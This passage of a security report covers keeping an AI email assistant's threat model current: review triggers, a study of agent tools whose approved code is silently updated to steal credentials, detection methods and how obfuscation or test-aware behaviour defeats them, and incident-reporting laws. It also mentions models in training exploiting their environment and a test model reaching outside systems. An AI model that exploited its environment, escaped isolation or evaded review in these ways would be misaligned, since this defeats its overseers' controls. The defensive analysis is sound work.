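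In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, says the company overpromised and is quietly withdrawing the promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. thezvi considers the four organisations credible but says they have less access than Altman promised, which seems fair. Anthropic also uses the phrase "employee-like access" for what it has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

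### Whether the laboratories could have foreseen it

OpenAI had named much of the danger 15 months before Pachocki explained that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among its research categories, which covered areas that might cause severe harm and for which OpenAI was still developing threat models. Anthropic says it had described both of its models' faults in earlier system cards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the trouble began two months before the breach, when models in training learned to exploit their environment. If staff knew of this at the time, OpenAI had a direct warning.

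In the companies' defence, predicting an attack is much harder than listing a risk category. OpenAI's research categories had not met its criteria for full tracking, which include being measurable, and OpenAI was already monitoring the work it thought riskiest. Before July, few managers would have agreed to spend a fifth more on inference to monitor models they believed were harmless.

Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is also weak support for the companies, because a laboratory that runs more than 140,000 tests should plan for events that rare, as Microsoft does for one-in-a-million failures. Anthropic found the six only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so either its routine monitoring had missed them or nobody had acted on what it found.

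The critics have the stronger argument on basic precautions. A threat model didn't need to include the exact path to Hugging Face, which nobody could have predicted. The entry "a model under test reaches somebody else's systems" would have been enough to justify blocking outside connections by default and checking the isolation before each run. Misconfiguration is among the most common failures in computing. The companies' defence is stronger on expensive measures, such as monitoring every run with tools.

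If developers should expect surprises, their safeguards shouldn't depend on correctly guessing what a model can do. OpenAI's August rules still partly depend on this, because the monitoring requirement starts at Sol's capability level and the strictest isolation applies to Astra and to cyber work. If OpenAI wrongly placed a new model below Sol, that model could again run with tools and without the required monitoring.

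## Keeping the threat model current between releases

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules after an incident forced a review. The email assistant's team would like to find out before an incident that its threat model is out of date. One of the team's checklist items has an expiry rule that already lists three reasons for another review.

### Three triggers for a review

A team that reviews its threat model only on set dates, only after changes to the system, or only after outside events will miss some needed updates.

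Reviews on fixed dates are the easiest to keep up, because someone can put them in a calendar. But if the team reviews its threat model every 90 days, an attack published at a random time goes unreviewed for 45 days on average. With yearly reviews, the average is six months.

Reviewing after each change focuses effort where new entry points are likely to appear. But a product can become more dangerous without changing. When prompt injection became public in 2022, applications that were already running turned out to be vulnerable. The team will also miss a review if a supplier makes a change and nobody tells them.

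Outside events, such as a published attack or an incident at another company, cover part of that gap, but only if someone reads the report and recognises that it applies to their own product. Outsiders are also unlikely to publish a flaw specific to one company's product, such as the assistant's calendar invitations skipping the draft rule.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines all three triggers. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires a developer that signs the code to assess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a material change in how it develops models, a serious incident or near miss involving its own or a similar model, and safeguards that have become less effective. Twelve months may suit a framework that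 covers a whole company, but it would be too long for the email assistant, whose tools may change every week.

### Changes that reopen the threat model

An AI product can change without a new release. Microsoft lists plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and external interfaces among the entry points for unsafe input, and each of these can change after launch.

| Change | How it can happen without a release | What the team checks again |
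|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the same name | All the attack cases and harmless tasks |
| New or updated tool | An administrator connects a tool, or its maker updates it | The tool's description, its code, and any new way for data to leave |
| New data source | Somebody connects the inbox that receives customers' complaints | Who can write to the source, and whether the harness treats it as untrusted |
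| Wider permission | An employee joins the group that can open salary files, so the assistant can search them too | The worst result of a successful injection |
| Memory | The supplier switches on a feature that remembers earlier sessions | Whether text from one email can affect a later session |

The permission row is easy to overlook because the assistant itself hasn't changed. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* says developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risk of each. A team that did this at launch would have to repeat both steps whenever the users' own permissions grew.

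These reviews can be short. If the supplier replaces the model, the owner of the threat model reruns the tests and reads the rows where results have changed. Changes to outside tools are harder to review because they can happen without the team knowing.

### An approved tool that changes its code

Users of an agent typically approve a tool once. When the tool's maker releases an update, the agent may run the new code under the old approval. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the tool update gap.

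In this attack, the updated tool keeps its name, description and permissions and still does its job, but its code also does something the user never asked for. Unlike Invariant Labs' poisoned tools, this one does its harm through its own code and gives the model nothing unusual to read, so training the model to resist injections doesn't help.

Kan and colleagues tested seven ready-made agent harnesses: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. The user asked the agent to tidy a text's formatting with an approved tool. The updated tool also tried to copy a file of fake credentials to a test server, place an order through a test service, or overwrite a research note. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they found evidence of it on the server, in the service or in the note. All seven harnesses ran the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so the results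 describe the harnesses and not the models that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic sell with them.

The updated tool achieved its extra goal in 2,098 of 2,100 tasks, and the user received the correct text in 2,092. A user who checked only the answer would almost never have noticed anything. The researchers also tried an update that put instructions in the tool's description and left the extra action to the model. That update worked only 20.2% of the time.

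Changing the model made little difference. Across four model settings in all seven frameworks, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, averaging 96.4%. It also worked with two other tools in every combination tested. The failures the researchers examined with those tools happened because the agent passed the tool badly formed data, which also spoiled the user's task. The paper's abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.6%, with no list of the tests averaged.

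The researchers had added a safeguard that the frameworks don't have by default, in which a language model reviewed a tool's code before its first use. When they submitted the malicious version first, the review kept it from running in all 105 rounds. When they submitted the harmless version first and later replaced it with the malicious one, the update wasn't reviewed. Even an excellent approval process could therefore give a company no protection after a tool's first update.

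### Checking the updates themselves

The obvious response is to examine every update, and Kan and colleagues tried three ways of doing so.

| Check | Malicious code | Harmless code |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new file with the old, strict limit | Blocked 3 of 3 updates | Blocked 22 of 40 updates |
| The same, loose limit | Blocked 1 of 3 updates | Blocked none of 40 updates |
| A language model reads the code | Blocked 98.3% of readable updates, but 6.7% after obfuscation | Blocked none of 100 readable updates, and 7 of 100 obfuscated ones |
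| Run the tool in isolation and watch what it does | Raised an alert in 30 of 30 runs | Raised no alerts in 30 runs |

Comparing files works badly because a harmful change can be smaller than a legitimate new feature. Code review did very well until the researchers obfuscated the code, making it hard to read without changing what it does. The attack then succeeded in 85.0% of tasks despite the review. Another scanner they tried effectively refused all obfuscated code, including all 20 harmless obfuscated updates. A company could do the same, but some makers obfuscate their code to protect their intellectual property.

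Watching the tool run gave the best results in the table. It failed completely, though, against a version that behaved well in the test environment and misbehaved in ordinary use: the check approved it in all ten runs. Kan and colleagues also object to the cost, since each check took about 113 seconds and $0.007 in model fees, against 18 seconds and $0.005 for a code review. This seems a minor objection for a company like the assistant's. With 12 tools that each change weekly, the checks would cost

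12 × 52 × $0.007 ≈ $4.40 a year,

plus about 20 hours of computer time. Missing a tool that can recognise the test is much more serious.

Kan and colleagues propose tying a tool's approval to the exact code somebody examined, rather than to the tool's name. The harness computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code and its dependencies. If the fingerprint changes, the approval lapses and the new version must pass review before it can run. Signatures can also show who published an update and how they built it.

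None of this shows whether the approved code is harmful, since a tool's rightful maker can sign a malicious update. The second half of the proposal therefore limits what the tool can do while it runs. For example, a tool for tidying text doesn't need internet access, so the operating system or network should block that access. The researchers argue for this combination but didn't test it as a whole.

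The attacker has to control the channel that delivers a tool's updates, so the near-perfect success rate doesn't measure how often the attack will happen. The researchers wrote the tools themselves and used fake data. But the same kind of attack has happened with ordinary software. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a back door to a widely used compression library.

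The assistant's team had locked each outside tool's description but not its code. The team can add a hash of the code for tools that run on the company's own machines. It never sees the code of tools on a supplier's server, so it can't hash that code and instead has to limit what the assistant sends to those tools and treat whatever they return as untrusted.

Locking the code also delays security fixes, because they now wait for review like any other update. The team should review these fixes first and, if it can't review one quickly, switch the tool off.

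### The routine work

A changed hash is useful only if someone acts on it, so each entry in the threat model needs a named owner. The owner should be one person with a deputy, because members of a team tend to expect someone else to look. When an owner changes jobs, they should hand over their entries before leaving.

Each entry should also link to the tests that check its defence, and an entry with no link should be treated as untested. Each test should link back to its entry, so that if the test fails after the supplier replaces the model, the owner knows which threat has reopened.

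Monitoring results often reach only the security staff who handle alerts. They may close forty alerts about odd drafts one by one, while the designers never learn that the filter no longer detects a type of email. A weekly count of blocked tool calls, discarded drafts and changed hashes, sent to the owners of the relevant entries, would show them this. The logs have to exist before an incident occurs. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and may be overwritten before the developer learns of the incident.

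Tables published by the research organisation RAND recommend similar practices: reviewing every change to training data, model code and configuration, keeping a central inventory of the models in use, and assessing their security regularly after deployment. The tables include a reason for each practice but no measurements of its effect.

Their threat labels also show how entries go stale. The labels follow OWASP's 2023 list, where LLM08 means excessive agency, but the eighth entry in the 2026 edition is hidden context exposure. A team that copied the labels without noting the edition would now point its readers to the wrong risk.

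People stop reading a long threat model that describes features the product no longer has. If the company removes the assistant's calendar tool, the owner should move the calendar entries to an archive with the date and the reason. The owner should archive the tests too, because the tool may come back. Signatories of the EU code must similarly record how and why each version of their frameworks changed.

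### Measuring how current the threat model is

Four figures give a rough idea of whether the work is getting done:

- Days to entry: from the first public report of an attack to its entry in the threat model.
- Days to test: from the same report to the first working test.
- Days to fix: from the same report to the release of a defence that passes the test.
- Share passing: entries whose test passes on the current version ÷ all entries.

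Here is a small register for the email assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Threat | Days to entry | Days to test | Days to fix | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email sends out a file | 3 | 6 | 14 | Pass |
| A planted email forwards itself to every contact | 5 | 7 | 9 | Pass |
| A tool's description contains instructions | 16 | 18 | 21 | Pass |
| An approved tool changes its code | 6 | 20 | Open after 28 | Fail |
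| Memory carries a planted instruction into a later session | 4 | None after 120 | Open after 120 | None |

The median time to entry is 5 days. Three of the five entries (60%) have a passing test.

The median time to fix depends on whether the team counts unfinished fixes. The three finished fixes took 9, 14 and 21 days, for a median of 14. Including the two open entries, which have both already taken more than 21 days, raises the median to 21. A team that counts only finished fixes can appear fast even if it never finishes the hard ones.

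Days to entry leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, because they have no row in the register. Someone from outside the team could check for these every quarter by picking ten recently published attacks and looking for each one in the register. If three are missing, the median of 5 days makes the team look faster than it is.

Counting the days to fix from the public report can also make a company look faster than it was. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the flaw became public, so its count would be negative, even though Aim had reported the flaw months earlier. The register therefore also needs the date of the first private report.

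Under days to test, a replay of one published email counts the same as a family of 100 cases. The share passing has a similar weakness, since a defence can pass its own tests and still fail against an adaptive attack. The share is also easy to manipulate. If the team deletes the memory entry, it rises to 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If the team splits the first row into five wordings that all pass, it rises to 7 ÷ 9, or about 78%. Neither change makes the product safer. Reporting the Critical entries separately and naming every entry that has no passing test would be more useful.

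### Learning from other organisations' attacks

The clock in the register starts only when somebody publishes an attack. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the supplier privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing. This keeps the details from attackers, but also from other companies with the same weakness. Teams with assistants like Copilot spent the first five months of 2025 unaware that attackers could send data out through an approved domain, while Aim and Microsoft knew. The delay is easier to justify when the flaw is in a single product than when it is in a design that many companies share.

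MITRE, which maintains ATLAS, has also run a voluntary scheme called AI Incident Sharing since October 2024. Organisations report attacks on their AI systems, and participants receive anonymised information about other members' incidents. Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, but it may also remove the details a designer needs most, such as which service forwarded the data.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the EU code must monitor news, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report them. The assistant's company is a downstream developer. If its model supplier has signed the code, the company should be able to report that the model followed instructions in a planted email, which might help the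 supplier's other customers.

### What the law requires

Developers of the largest models also have formal duties to review their safety frameworks and report incidents. In early December 2026 these are the main ones:

| Rules | Status | Review of the framework | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Every 12 months, or sooner with good reason | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
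| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Keep the published framework up to date | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | At least once a year | 72 hours |

The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the EU code as a voluntary tool that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duty to report serious incidents is binding. In the United States, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* contrasts New York's deadline with California's and adds that a similar Illinois law, with independent audits, also starts in 2027. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

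The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must describe what would trigger an update to their framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't make a business a developer under the law. These duties therefore don't apply to the email assistant's company, though they may all apply to its model supplier.

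Even the supplier wouldn't have to report the stolen price list. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain conduct by a model. It then recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
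- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes the same threshold in California of 50 people or $1 billion. Under these laws, prompt injection matters only as a possible cause of much greater harm. A planted email that emptied every mailbox in a large company would normally fall far short of the threshold. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, as far as is known, and probably did much less than $1 billion in damage, so under New York's definitions it would have to count as the fourth kind or not at all.

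The European Union says in the AI Act's recitals that developers' cybersecurity should account for people circumventing safety measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that signatories of the code must report. A large theft through prompt injection might therefore have to be reported, but Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

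Prompt injection is more likely to trigger the code's review duty than its reporting duty. A material weakening of safeguards can be grounds for an early assessment even before anyone is harmed, so a new injection technique that defeated a model's protections against helping with cyberattacks could be enough. The code covers models, not the products built on them, but developers are supposed to consider the software others may put their model into.

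Data-protection law may still require the assistant's company to report a stolen inbox, because the duty depends on whose data leaked, not how it leaked.

Other companies will learn little from the American reports for some time. The California Legislature exempted the state's reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that state legislators and the governor will see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the state will start producing its own reports on these incidents in 2027. New York also keeps its reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2028.
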